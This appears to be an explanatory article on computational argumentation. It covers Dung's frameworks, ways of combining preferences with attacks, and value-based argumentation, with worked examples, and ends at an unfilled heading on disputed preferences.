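# Computational argumentation and reasoning about human preferences in learning agents

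## Arguments, attacks and what can be accepted

Computational argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence that represents a disagreement as a set of arguments, some of which attack others, and computes which arguments a reasoner can accept together. Phan Minh Dung published its standard model in 1995. Researchers have since applied the model to planning, medical decisions and learning agents, which are programs or robots that choose actions and learn from the results. For these agents, the disagreement is often about what people want.

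Human preferences are hard to learn from, partly because they are incomplete. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preferential gap" for cases where a person neither prefers one of two options nor likes them equally. Its example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a materially secure country without political freedoms. Giving each option a score cannot represent this gap, because either one score is higher or the two are equal.

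Preferences also shift. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a single available kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six cases appeared twice in every session. Among the 404 participants who completed at least three sessions, people changed their answer to an identical case about 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. Some participants seemed to simplify how they decided over the sessions, while others' answers looked closer to random, perhaps from tiredness or inattention. Keswani and colleagues think an AI system should follow a real change of mind and ignore a slip, but the two are hard to tell apart from choices alone. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that preferences come in layers, some of them long-term, so a system that matches a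 person's preferences at one moment may misrepresent their longer-term commitments.

An agent learning what a person wants has to act on what it knows so far and still be able to retract its conclusions. Ward, Belardinelli and Toni (2022) recommend argumentation for this reason in *Argumentative Reward Learning*. Their agent draws tentative conclusions about the person's preferences and can retract them if it has misunderstood or if the person's objective changes. Another advantage is that an argument can include the reason for its conclusion. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which a ranking of options alone leaves out.

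### Dung's framework

Arguments, unlike proofs, are defeasible. Other arguments can dispute an argument's conclusion, and further arguments can attack those in turn (Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, 2011, *An introduction to argumentation semantics*). Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, modelled this using only arguments and the attacks between them. An *abstract argumentation framework*, written (A, R), consists of some arguments, collected in the set A, and the attacks between them, collected in R. Each attack is an ordered pair (a, b), which means that a attacks b. One can draw the framework as a graph, with a dot for each argument and an arrow for each attack.

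The theory leaves out everything else about an argument, including its wording and how plausible it sounds, so the same mathematics can cover a rule that recommends an action, a reason for a choice, or a recording of how a robot behaved. This is also a limitation. *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, a later handbook chapter by Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, splits the use of argumentation for drawing inferences into three steps: build the arguments and attacks from some body of knowledge, work out which arguments to accept, and read off the conclusions. Dung's theory covers only the middle step, so if a designer specifies the wrong attacks, those attacks still determine which arguments are accepted.

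The definitions build on one another:

- A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks a member. An argument that attacks itself can never belong to such a set.
- A set *defends* an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. An argument without attackers needs no help, so even the empty set defends it.
- A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
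- A *complete extension* is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends.
- The *grounded extension* is the smallest complete extension. Every framework has exactly one, though it may be empty.
- A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. Every framework has at least one.
- A *stable extension* is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. Some frameworks have none.

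An "extension" is a set of arguments that one can accept together under a given rule. The grounded extension suits a sceptic, who accepts only what is unavoidable, while a preferred extension suits someone who wants to accept as much as is defensible. The term "preferred" does not refer to anyone's preferences.

An equivalent approach gives each argument one of three labels. In a complete labelling, an argument is *in* exactly when all its attackers are out, *out* exactly when at least one attacker is in, and *undecided* otherwise. The arguments labelled in form a complete extension, and each complete extension corresponds to one such labelling. Unlike the extension alone, the labelling shows whether an argument is excluded because an accepted argument attacks it or because the conflict around it is unresolved.

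### Two small frameworks

Here are three arguments about a drive. Argument c is "take the coast road, because it is the quickest". Argument b, "roadworks block the coast road this week", attacks c. Argument a, "the roadworks ended yesterday", attacks b.

The three arguments form eight possible sets, of which the empty set, {a}, {b}, {c} and {a, c} are conflict-free. The set {b} is not admissible because b does not attack its attacker, a, and {c} is not admissible because c does not attack its attacker, b. The other three are admissible. The empty set is not complete because it defends a, which has no attackers, but does not contain it. The set {a} is not complete because it defends c, by attacking c's only attacker, but does not contain c. Only {a, c} contains every argument it defends, so it is the only complete extension, and therefore the grounded extension and the only preferred one.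 It is also stable, because a attacks b, the only argument outside the set. The labels are therefore a in, b out and c in, and the driver takes the coast road.

In a finite framework, one can find the grounded extension without listing all the sets. Dung writes F(S) for the set of all arguments that S defends, and one starts from the empty set and applies F until nothing changes. Here F(∅) = {a}, F({a}) = {a, c}, and F({a, c}) = {a, c}, so the grounded extension is {a, c}. In terms of labels, the procedure marks every argument without attackers "in", marks every argument they attack "out", and repeats on the remaining arguments. Any argument left unlabelled is undecided.

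In the other basic case, two arguments attack each other. *Argumentation Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2014 paper by Gao and Toni on robot soccer, illustrates this with h, "let's have dinner at home", and r, "let's have dinner in a restaurant". The conflict-free sets are the empty set, {h} and {r}. All three are admissible, since h and r each attack their only attacker. All three are also complete, because the empty set defends neither argument, {h} defends only h, and {r} defends only r. The grounded extension is therefore empty, and both arguments are undecided. The preferred extensions are {h} and {r}, and both are stable. A sceptical reasoner accepts neither plan. A bolder one accepts one of them, but nothing in the graph favours either. Gao and Toni then break the tie by ranking cheapness above saving time, which cancels r's attack on h and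 leaves dinner at home as the accepted plan.

Scepticism can go further than seems reasonable. In an example from Baroni and colleagues, h and r still attack each other, but both also attack a third argument, x, which attacks a fourth, y. Whether h or r is accepted, x is defeated and y can be accepted. So y belongs to both preferred extensions, {h, y} and {r, y}, while the grounded extension remains empty. A designer who picks the grounded extension for safety also has to accept that it can leave out arguments like y.

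An odd-length ring of attacks can leave no argument acceptable. Suppose a attacks b, b attacks c and c attacks a. Accepting a requires b to defend it against c, but a attacks b, and the same problem arises for b and c. The empty set is therefore the only admissible set, and there is no stable extension.

Dung shows that human preferences can produce a ring like this. In the stable marriage problem, men and women rank one another, and the task is to arrange marriages so that no man and woman both prefer each other to their partners. Dung treats every possible couple as an argument. One couple attacks another when they share a member and that member prefers the partner in the attacking couple. The stable extensions are then exactly the stable arrangements. If any two people may marry, however, three people can each love the next in a circle, and no stable arrangement or stable extension exists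 for them. Dung concludes that a missing stable extension need not be an error in the model, because the situation itself may have no settled answer.

### Taking a conclusion back

If the arguments in the driving example arrive one at a time, the driver at first has only c, which has no attackers, and accepts it. When b arrives, b is in and c is out, so the driver gives up the coast road. When a arrives, b is out and c is in again. This return of c is usually called *reinstatement*. No step deleted an argument, and each conclusion was right for the arguments available at the time.

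A new argument can also end a standoff. In Dung's opening example, representatives of two warring countries argue about who is to blame for blocking negotiations. The first says that the second's government does not recognise theirs, and the second replies that the lack of recognition is mutual. These two arguments attack each other, so the grounded extension is empty. Then the first speaker adds that the other government is a terrorist government, which would justify the refusal to recognise it. This new argument attacks the reply and has no attackers, so the grounded extension now contains both of the first speaker's arguments. The second speaker could answer the accusation, which might change the result again.

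Logicians call this kind of reasoning *non-monotonic* because an extra argument can shrink the set of accepted ones. In classical logic, which is monotonic, an extra premise never removes a conclusion. Dung's paper proves that the function F *is* monotonic, but that result concerns a fixed framework, where a larger set of arguments defends at least as much as a smaller one. The non-monotonicity appears when the framework itself changes.

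Dung also showed that several earlier systems for non-monotonic reasoning, including Raymond Reiter's default logic, are special cases of argumentation. Those systems let a reasoner assume that a bird flies until told that it is a penguin. Dung's framework gives a common account of when such an assumption can be kept.

An argumentation framework gives a learning agent a definite link between an objection and its consequences. Once b attacks c, the definitions determine whether c can still be accepted, and anyone can trace the reason. A neural network also changes its predictions after retraining on new answers, but it is much harder to say in advance which predictions will change.

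"Accept" has a weak meaning here. The retrospective *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, which appeared 25 years after the paper whose title it repeats, distinguishes accepting from believing, since a person may accept a supreme court's decision without believing it was right. An accepted argument survives the objections in the graph, but it may still be false, and an objection that nobody thought to include has no effect.

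### Frameworks without cycles

Every definition of acceptance gave the same result for the chain, but the results differed for the standoff because it contains a cycle, meaning a route along the attack arrows that returns to its starting point. A mutual attack is the shortest cycle between two arguments.

A finite framework without cycles has exactly one complete extension. A walk from any argument to one of its attackers, then to an attacker of that one, and so on, never visits the same argument twice because there are no cycles. Since there are finitely many arguments, the walk must end at one with no attackers. Any complete labelling must mark that argument in and everything it attacks out. Once these arguments are removed, the remaining framework still has no cycles, so if any arguments are left, at least one has no remaining attackers. Any attackers it originally had are already out,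 so it must be in. Repeating this step labels every argument in or out without any choice, so there is only one complete labelling, and it leaves nothing undecided. The corresponding extension is therefore grounded, preferred and stable.

Dung proved the result for a broader class that he called well-founded frameworks, which have no endless sequence of arguments in which each is attacked by the next.

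Baroni and colleagues note that, for finite frameworks, this is the same as having no cycles, and that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose a attacks b, while b and c attack each other. Although b and c form a cycle, a has no attackers and rules out b, so c is accepted and {a, c} is again the only complete extension.

In practice, this means a designer does not have to choose between cautious and bold definitions. It also suggests why preferences are so useful in argumentation. In the dinner example, ranking cheapness above saving time removed one of the two arrows, which broke the cycle.

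### Learning by trial and error

The agents that use these frameworks mostly learn by *reinforcement learning*, improving by acting in an environment and observing what happens. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as the positions of the players and the ball. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that measures how good that step was. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run.

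The agent aims for a high *return*, the total reward along a trajectory. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually reduces the weight of later rewards, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. If γ is 0.9 and the only reward is 1 on the third step, the return is 0.81.

In many problems the agent doesn't know the rewards or the effects of its actions beforehand. The learning method that Gao and Toni use therefore keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and corrects it after every step. Suppose the estimate is 2, the action earns a reward of 1, and the estimate for the next state and action is 4. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the reward plus the discounted next estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. The old estimate is 2.6 lower, so an agent that corrects half of each error raises it to 3.3. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate,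 but on a small fraction of steps it picks at random, because otherwise it might never discover a better action.

All of this depends on the reward being a good stand-in for what people want. Designers often write the reward by hand, though an agent can also learn it from people's comparisons of trajectories, as in Ward and colleagues' work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see limits to what either kind of reward can express. A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot easily represent keeping a promise, because whether an action keeps a promise depends on what happened earlier. And because each trajectory gets a single total, any two trajectories are comparable, so the reward cannot represent a preferential gap. An argumentation framework can at least label an unresolved conflict "undecided", although that label may equally result from a missing argument or a badly specified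 attack.

### What a preference can be about

People who write about these systems use the word "preference" for at least three different things.

A preference can be about which argument is stronger. In *On the Existence of an Inverse Solution for Preference-Based Reductions in Argumentation*, Zaninotto, Yun and colleagues (2026) describe preferences over arguments as the arguments' relative importance or desirability from some point of view. For example, someone who does not care whether it rains tomorrow may still rank an argument based on a weather service's forecast above one based on a neighbour's guess, because they trust the service more.

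A preference can rank values, as when someone cares more about saving money than saving time. Unlike a preference between two particular arguments, this ranking applies to every argument that promotes those values, including ones nobody has made yet.

A preference can also be about which outcome a person wants, such as dinner at home. We cannot infer the person's ranking of values from that outcome alone, since people stay at home to save money, to have a quiet evening or out of habit. Knowing the ranking is not enough to predict the outcome either, because a person who puts cheapness first will want the restaurant on a night when it is cheaper.

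Systems often turn one of these kinds of preference into another. Ward and colleagues ask a person to compare two trajectories, which are outcomes, but their framework treats trajectories as arguments, so the answer becomes a preference between arguments. Gao and Toni's soccer players rely on a ranking of values, but the researchers chose that ranking from their knowledge of the game, not from any user's wishes. Even a plain preference between outcomes is ambiguous. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list three readings: a disposition to choose one option, a liking for it, and a considered judgement in its favour. When a participant in the kidney study picked a different patient the second time, their considered judgement may not have changed.

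## Four rules for combining preferences with attacks

In the dinner example, eating at home and eating out attacked each other, and a preference decided between them by cancelling one of the attacks. But many attacks run in only one direction. When a weaker argument attacks a stronger one that does not attack back, it is less obvious what effect the preference should have. Researchers have proposed four rules for this case.

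### Preference-based frameworks

Amgoud and Cayrol's *On the Acceptability of Arguments in Preference-based Argumentation* (1998) presented an early abstract framework with preferences, which they developed further in 2002. A *preference-based framework* is a triple (A, R, ≻), where A is a set of arguments, R is the set of attacks, and x ≻ y means that x is preferred to y. Some pairs may be unranked, but no two arguments can each be preferred to the other. Most authors also require the order to be transitive. The order could reflect, for example, how certain an argument's premises are, but the framework does not specify its source.

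Amgoud and Cayrol start from the idea that an argument can defend itself against any less preferred attacker. Their earlier work accepted only arguments that could defend themselves against every attacker, which was too strict. Suppose B attacks A and C attacks B, with B preferred to A and C preferred to B. A cannot defend itself, but C successfully attacks A's only attacker, so A should be acceptable. Amgoud and Cayrol therefore work out which attacks succeed and apply Dung's definitions to those alone. An attack that succeeds is a *defeat*, and a rule for turning attacks and preferences into defeats is a *reduction*.

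The difficult cases are those in which an argument b attacks an argument a although a is preferred to b. Amgoud and Vesic (2014) call these *critical attacks* in *Rich preference-based argumentation frameworks*.

### The rules

Amgoud and Cayrol's rule drops critical attacks. Amgoud and Vesic proposed turning them round. In 2018 Kaci, van der Torre and Villata, in *Preference in Abstract Argumentation*, added two more rules. For any arguments x and y, the four are:

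- **Deletion.** x defeats y if x attacks y and y is not preferred to x.
- **Reversal.** x defeats y if the deletion condition holds, or if y attacks x, x does not attack y, and x ≻ y.
- **Retention.** x defeats y if the deletion condition holds, or if x attacks y and y does not attack x.
- **Two-way.** x defeats y if any of the conditions above holds.

All four rules leave an attack unchanged if it is not critical. If two arguments attack each other and one is preferred, all four remove the less preferred argument's attack. They differ only when b attacks a, a does not attack b, and a is preferred. Deletion then removes the attack, reversal replaces it with an attack from a on b, retention keeps it, and two-way keeps it and adds an attack from a on b. These outcomes cover every possible combination of attacks between two arguments, so a fifth rule would have to do something other than change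 the attacks between a and b in this case. Kaci and colleagues also suspect that few new rules of this kind remain to be found.

The driving example shows how much the choice of rule matters. In it, the news that the roadworks have ended (a) attacks the report of roadworks (b), which attacks taking the coast road (c), and the driver accepts a and c. Now suppose b comes from the highways agency and a from a neighbour, so that b ≻ a and the attack from a on b is critical.

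Under deletion, only the attack from b on c remains, so the driver accepts both a and b and concludes both that the roadworks have ended and that they are still blocking the road. Under reversal, b defeats both a and c, so the driver accepts only b. Under retention, nothing changes, and the driver takes the coast road on the neighbour's word. Under the two-way rule, a and b defeat each other, so the grounded extension is empty and the preferred extensions are {a, c} and {b}.

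Kaci and colleagues test the rules on the three-argument ring (a attacks b, b attacks c, c attacks a), where no argument is acceptable without preferences. Adding b ≻ a makes the attack from a on b critical. The preferred extensions in the two examples are:

| | Deletion | Reversal | Retention | Two-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, with b ≻ a | {a, b} | {b} | {a, c} | {a, c} and {b} |
| Ring, with b ≻ a | {a, b} | {b} | ∅ | {b} |

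In the ring, retention leaves the attacks as they were, so there is still no stable extension and every other kind of extension is empty. The two-way rule has two complete extensions, the empty set and {b}, so a cautious reasoner accepts nothing and a bolder one accepts b. Deletion removes the attack on b, leaving b with no attackers. Since b defeats c, the only attacker of a, a becomes acceptable too. Adding the example's only preference therefore gets a accepted, even though that preference counts against a. Kaci and colleagues see a reason to accept b here, and perhaps c, but none to accept a.

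### Objections to deletion and reversal

Amgoud and Vesic have argued against deletion since 2009. In an example from *Repairing Preference-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, an expert argues that a violin is expensive because Stradivari made it, and a three-year-old says that Stradivari did not make it. The child's argument attacks the expert's, but deletion drops the attack because the expert's argument is much stronger. Both arguments then end up in the same extension even though they conflict, and an extension is supposed to represent a coherent point of view.

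This can produce a contradiction. Amgoud and Vesic (2011), in *A new approach for preference-based argumentation frameworks*, start from three statements: x, "not y", and "if x then y", of which x is the most certain. In their system, an argument attacks another by contradicting one of its premises. Together, "not y" and "if x then y" give an argument for "not x", which attacks the argument for x. The argument for x does not attack back, because x alone contradicts neither "not y" nor "if x then y". Deletion drops this critical attack, and one of the resulting stable extensions supports both x and "not x".

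The mistake can also affect other arguments, as in Amgoud and Vesic's longer version of the violin dispute. A second child argues that the violin is solid because Stradivari made it, and the first child argues that it is uninteresting because it is not solid. The first child's denial that Stradivari made the violin attacks both the expert's argument and the second child's. Deletion accepts this denial alongside the expert's argument. The denial then defeats the second child's argument, so deletion also accepts the claim that the violin is uninteresting. Reversal accepts the expert's and the second child's arguments and rejects both of the first child's.

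Reversal also has a counterexample, from Kaci and colleagues. A parent refuses to let a child watch television on a weekday evening because the child has classes. The child replies that the classes have been cancelled. If the parent's argument is preferred, reversal makes it defeat the child's, so the refusal stands even though the parent has not answered the child's point. Kaci and colleagues think the parent should need a further argument against the child's, as retention requires.

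The violin and television examples have the same framework, with two arguments, one attack, and a preference for the attacked argument. No rule that uses only this information can side with the expert in one case and the child in the other. The examples differ in what the preference is about. The expert is more reliable on the point the three-year-old disputes, whereas a parent's authority has no bearing on whether classes were cancelled.

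Other cases suit deletion. Suppose "the restaurant is expensive" attacks "let's eat at the restaurant, because it is quick", and the person cares more about time than money. They can accept that the restaurant is expensive and still go. Under reversal, they would have to reject a true statement about the prices, and under retention, they would have to give up the plan. The attack here is a reason against a plan, and the person can accept both arguments without contradiction. A designer therefore has to decide what an attack means in their system before choosing a rule.

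Some researchers take problems like these as a reason to handle preferences only where the arguments have internal structure. Systems with structured arguments still require a choice of rule. *The Effect of Preferences in Abstract Argumentation under a Claim-Centric View* (Bernreiter, Dvořák and colleagues, 2024) notes that ABA+, which builds arguments from assumptions and rules, uses a form of reversal, while some versions of ASPIC+, another system with structured arguments, use deletion.

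### When every attack is mutual

The four rules agree if every attack is mutual, meaning that x attacks y exactly when y attacks x. All four include the deletion condition. Beyond that, reversal adds a defeat of y by x only if y attacks x and x does not attack y, and retention adds one only if x attacks y and y does not attack x. Neither can happen when all attacks are mutual. The two-way rule adds only these two conditions, so all four rules produce the same defeats and the same extensions of every kind.

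This reasoning applies to each pair of arguments separately, so the rules agree on any mutual attack, even in a framework that also contains one-way attacks. This is why the dinner example did not require choosing a rule.

Deletion is also safe when attacks are mutual. At most one of two arguments can be preferred to the other, so at least one of the two attacks remains and the pair can never be accepted together. Amgoud and Vesic prove that, with mutual attacks, applying preferences can remove preferred or stable extensions but never add new ones. A stable extension is removed exactly when some argument outside it is preferred to every member with which that argument conflicts.

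If no argument attacks itself and the preference order is transitive, a finite framework still has at least one stable extension. We can build one by accepting an argument to which no other is preferred, rejecting everything that conflicts with it, and repeating with the remaining arguments. No rejected argument was preferred to the accepted one that caused its rejection, so the accepted one defeats it.

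This can fail if preferences are not transitive. Suppose three plans, a, b and c, all conflict with one another, and a person prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. Removing the attack from the less preferred plan in each pair leaves a ring in which a attacks b, b attacks c, and c attacks a, so no argument is acceptable. Someone who answers comparisons inconsistently could easily give such preferences.

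Making every attack mutual would avoid the whole problem, but Amgoud and Vesic argue that this fails for arguments built in ordinary logic. They are replying to Souhila Kaci, who has argued that a conflict is always symmetric, and that a one-way attack is a symmetric conflict to which someone has already applied a preference. In their example, no two of the three statements contradict each other, so the three arguments that each consist of one statement do not attack one another. If all attacks were mutual, each of these arguments would also attack its own attackers, so the set would defend itself and some preferred extension would contain all three, even though the three statements together are inconsistent. With one-way attacks, the set cannot defend the argument for x against the argument for "not x", so it is not admissible.

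### Adding preferences one at a time

Because examples pull in different directions, Kaci and colleagues compare the rules on general principles. They propose six:

- *Conflict-freeness*: no extension contains both an argument and one that it attacks.
- *Selection*: adding preferences can remove extensions but never create new ones.
- *Selection from nothing*: the same, but only for a framework that had no preferences before.
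- *Refinement*: after preferences are added, every extension contains one of the earlier extensions.
- *Growth*: an argument that belonged to every extension still does after preferences are added.
- *Number*: adding preferences never increases the number of extensions.

A later handbook chapter, also called *Preference in Abstract Argumentation*, extends the list to ten. Bernreiter, Dvořák and Woltran give the updated results in *Abstract argumentation with conditional preferences* (2024). For the original six principles, the table shows which of the four kinds of extension (complete, grounded, preferred and stable) satisfy each one:

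| | Deletion | Reversal | Retention | Two-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict-freeness | none | all | all | all |
| Selection | none | none | complete, stable | none |
| Selection from nothing | none | none | complete, stable | none |
| Refinement | none | none | complete, grounded, stable | none |
| Growth | none | none | complete, grounded | none |
| Number | grounded | grounded | all | grounded |

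Deletion does not satisfy refinement or growth for complete and grounded extensions. The 2018 table listed it as satisfying both, on the grounds that deletion only removes attacks, and the later table corrects this. Removing an attack can also remove a defence. In the driving example, deletion changes the only complete extension from {a, c} to {a, b}, so the driver loses c.

Growth matters most when a system asks a person for preferences one question at a time. After each answer, the system can work out what the person accepts so far. If growth holds, later answers can add conclusions but never remove them, so the system could act on a conclusion before it has finished asking. Kaci and colleagues suggest that the current extension could also guide which question to ask next. Growth covers only new preferences, so a new argument can still overturn any conclusion.

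It is less clear that growth is always desirable. The driver's statement that they trust the agency more than the neighbour seems a good reason to give up the coast road, but under retention they keep it.

*Immunity*, one of the four later principles, requires that any argument that does not attack itself and is preferred to every other argument belong to at least one extension. No method that agrees with Dung when there are no preferences can satisfy immunity, growth and conflict-freeness together. In the violin example without preferences, the only extension contains just the child's argument. Once the preference for the expert is added, growth requires the child's argument to stay in every extension, and immunity requires the expert's argument to be in at least one. Some extension then contains both, which conflict-freeness forbids. Deletion violates conflict-freeness and growth, reversal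 violates growth, and retention violates immunity for all four kinds of extension.

### Choosing among extensions

All four rules ignore a preference between two arguments that do not attack each other, and none of them changes anything when no attack is critical. Amgoud and Vesic give an example in which a attacks b, b attacks c, c attacks d and d attacks a. The stable extensions are {a, c} and {b, d}. If a is preferred to b and c to d, the attack within each pair runs from the stronger argument to the weaker one, so no rule changes anything. Yet {a, c} looks better, and if the two extensions supported different decisions, the preferences should help to choose between them.

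The alternative is to leave the attacks alone, compute the extensions, and use the preferences to pick the best ones. To compare two extensions, Kaci and colleagues look at the arguments that appear in only one of them. Extension E is at least as good as E′ unless some argument found only in E′ is preferred to some argument found only in E. An extension is best if no other is better.

There are several other ways to compare sets, and they can give different results. Amgoud and Vesic describe a "democratic" comparison, which ranks a set higher if each argument found only in the other set is weaker than some argument found only in this one. An "elitist" comparison ranks a set higher if each argument found only in it is stronger than some argument found only in the other. If {a} competes with {b, c} and the only preference is a ≻ b, the elitist comparison ranks {a} higher. The democratic comparison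 ranks neither set higher, because a is not preferred to c.

From their table, Kaci and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants both conflict-freeness and growth should use either retention or their version of extension selection, with grounded or complete extensions. But selection satisfies growth trivially in these cases, because preferences never change the conclusions. There is only one grounded extension, so there is nothing to choose from. The grounded extension is also contained in every other complete extension, so it never loses a comparison, and the arguments common to all the best complete extensions are always the same. With preferred extensions, preferences can change the conclusions, but growth fails. In one of Kaci and colleagues' examples, a ≻ d selects {a, c} over {b, d}. Adding b ≻ a makes both best again, so a person who answers the second question loses the conclusions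 drawn from the first.

Selection also cannot help in the violin example, because without preferences the only extension contains the child's argument. Amgoud and Vesic therefore use both methods. They reverse the critical attacks, compute the extensions, and then choose the best of these.

Their 2009 paper instead builds preferences into the definition of an extension. It compares all conflict-free sets, including those that are not extensions in Dung's sense. In the version that generalises stable extensions, set A is at least as good as set B if, for every argument found only in B, some argument found only in A either is stronger than it or makes a non-critical attack on it. The expert's argument then beats the child's because the sets containing them are compared from the start.

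### Complexity and conclusions

Applying any of the four rules means checking each attack against the preferences, which is quick. *Abstract argumentation with conditional preferences* points out that, under all four rules, preference-based frameworks are therefore no harder to reason with than Dung's. Preferences can also make reasoning much easier. If the order ranks every pair of arguments and no argument attacks itself, every defeat under reversal runs from a stronger argument to a weaker one. The defeats cannot form a cycle, so there is only one complete extension. Amgoud and Vesic compute it in time proportional to the square of the number of arguments.

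Computation becomes harder when preferences depend on which arguments one accepts, as when someone prefers tea to coffee only in the afternoon. Each set of arguments then has its own preference order, and the set must be an extension under that order. Suppose a attacks b, and b is preferred to a only if one accepts b alone. Under reversal, {a} and {b} are both grounded extensions, each under its own preferences. Deciding whether an argument belongs to some grounded extension, which can be done quickly in Dung's framework, becomes NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

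Further differences appear when the conclusions matter more than the arguments for them. A person can have a strong and a weak reason for the same conclusion. In an example from Bernreiter and colleagues' 2022 preprint, a and a′ both conclude α and both attack b, which concludes β. The argument b attacks a and is preferred to a′. Without the preference, the only stable extension is {a, a′}, which concludes only α. Deletion drops the attack from a′ on b, which gives two stable extensions, {a, a′} and {a′, b}. Their conclusion sets are {α} and {α, β}, and the first is strictly contained in the second.

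Two extensions are harder to read as rival positions when one only adds to what the other concludes. Bernreiter and colleagues prove that, for preferred and stable extensions, retention is the only one of the four rules that always prevents this, provided that arguments with the same conclusion attack the same targets before preferences are applied.

Deletion is also the hardest rule to compute with at this level. Checking whether some stable extension supports exactly a given set of conclusions is NP-complete under deletion, but there is a fast method under the other three rules. Because those rules never remove a conflict entirely, the method can build the largest candidate set of arguments directly, without searching through combinations.

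## Preferences that come from values or are themselves disputed

The four rules require an existing order over arguments. Ranking arguments pair by pair is tedious and hard to justify, so some researchers derive the order from a ranking of values, others from further arguments, and others from a ranking of the premises and rules inside the arguments.

### Values and audiences

*Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) starts from disputes that neither side can settle by proof, such as whether to raise taxes to promote equality or lower them to promote enterprise. Both sides may agree about the effects of each policy and value both equality and enterprise, but disagree about which matters more. Bench-Capon formalizes the philosopher Chaïm Perelman's view that an argument addresses an audience with its own ranking of values.

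A *value-based framework* is a five-part tuple (A, R, V, val, P):

- A is a finite set of arguments.
- R is the set of attacks. No argument attacks itself.
- V is a set of values.
- val gives each argument the one value that it promotes or defends.
- P is the set of *audiences*, one for each possible ordering of the values.

An audience is therefore an ordering of values, and two people who rank the values the same way are the same audience. For a given audience, argument x defeats argument y if x attacks y and the audience does not rank y's value above x's. An attack between arguments that promote the same value thus always succeeds. This is the deletion rule, with the order over arguments taken from the order over values.

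If every argument had its own value, a value-based framework would be an ordinary preference-based framework. Values are useful when many arguments share a few of them, because ranking one value above another can then settle many attacks.

An argument is *objectively acceptable* if it belongs to every preferred extension for every audience. It is *subjectively acceptable* if it belongs to some preferred extension for some audience, though Bench-Capon mostly uses this term for arguments that some audiences accept and others reject. "Objectively" here means that nobody can reject the argument just by ranking the values differently, not that the argument is true.

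### Hal and Carla

Hal has diabetes and has lost his insulin in an accident that he did not cause. With a coma approaching, he runs to the home of Carla, who is also diabetic. She is out, so he lets himself in and takes some of hers. Was he justified, and does he owe her compensation? Bench-Capon takes the case from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman and represents it with three arguments:

- A (life): Hal was justified, because a person may use other people's property to save their own life.
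- B (property): It is wrong to infringe other people's property rights. B attacks A.
- C (property): If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights. C attacks B.

C defeats B for both audiences because B and C both promote property. For the audience that ranks life above property, B's attack on A fails anyway. For the audience that ranks property above life, that attack would succeed, but C already defeats B. Both audiences accept {A, C}, so Hal may take the insulin but must pay for it.

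The legal scholar George Christie did not want to insist on payment and added a fourth argument:

- D (life): Someone too poor to pay should still be allowed to take the insulin, because nobody should die for being poor. D attacks C.

If life ranks first, D defeats C, leaving B with no accepted attacker. B's attack on A fails, so this audience accepts {A, B, D}, which Bench-Capon gives as Christie's conclusion. If property ranks first, D's attack on C fails and C defeats B, so the audience accepts {A, C, D}. These results fit Bench-Capon's statement that C now depends on putting property above life, while A remains objectively acceptable.

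| | Life above property | Property above life |
|---|---|---|
| Coleman's version | {A, C} | {A, C} |
| Christie's version | {A, B, D} | {A, C, D} |

Without values, Christie's version is a chain of attacks whose only extension is {B, D}, so A is rejected. Adding values lets a speaker defend Hal to any listener without first finding out how that listener ranks life and property.

The set {A, B, D} contains both A and B, although B attacks A. Amgoud and Vesic include value-based frameworks in their criticism of deletion because it allows such sets. In this case the combination makes sense, because Hal may have infringed Carla's rights and still been justified, just as someone can accept that a restaurant is expensive and go there anyway.

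Someone who wants Hal to pay might attack D with another property argument, that poverty is no defence for theft. This cannot help, because an audience that puts life first ignores the attack and one that puts property first already accepted C. A life-based objection has more effect, such as the claim that Hal endangered Carla's life (F), which attacks A. Christie can reply with C, since Carla's life is not in danger if Hal compensates her properly. But C promotes property, so its attack on F succeeds, and the argument that Hal may save his life survives, only for people who rank property above life.

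Whether Carla had plenty of insulin at home should not depend on anyone's values. Bench-Capon therefore treats fact as an extra value that every audience must rank first, so the argument that Carla had plenty defeats F for every audience. If nobody knows how much she had, that argument and its denial attack each other. Both have the value of fact, so neither outranks the other, and even a single audience has two preferred extensions. An audience that ranks life above property accepts A in one extension and rejects it in the other.

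### What a ranking of values can settle

Values can also break cycles. Suppose again that a attacks b, b attacks c and c attacks a, but that a promotes life while b and c promote property. If life ranks first, c's attack on a fails and the audience accepts {a, c}. If property ranks first, a's attack on b fails and the audience accepts {a, b}. Both audiences accept a, so it is objectively acceptable, although no argument in the cycle was acceptable without values.

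More generally, an audience that ranks every pair of values has exactly one preferred extension, provided that no cycle consists of arguments with a single value. Any other cycle must include an attack by an argument with a lower-ranked value on one with a higher-ranked value, and that attack fails. The defeats therefore contain no cycles, and the standard step-by-step procedure finds the extension in time proportional to the number of attacks. Checking whether an argument is objectively acceptable is harder because it may require trying every ordering of the values. Two values have two orderings, five have 120, and ten have more than 3.6 million. Bench-Capon expects the number of values to be small, and often just two.

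The model also assumes that everyone agrees on the arguments, the attacks, the value behind each argument and the worth of every value. Deciding which value an argument promotes can take substantial work. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Value-based Argumentation* describes doing this with argumentation schemes, which are templates for arguments, such as "in these circumstances, do this, because it would promote that value".

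### Arguing about the preference itself

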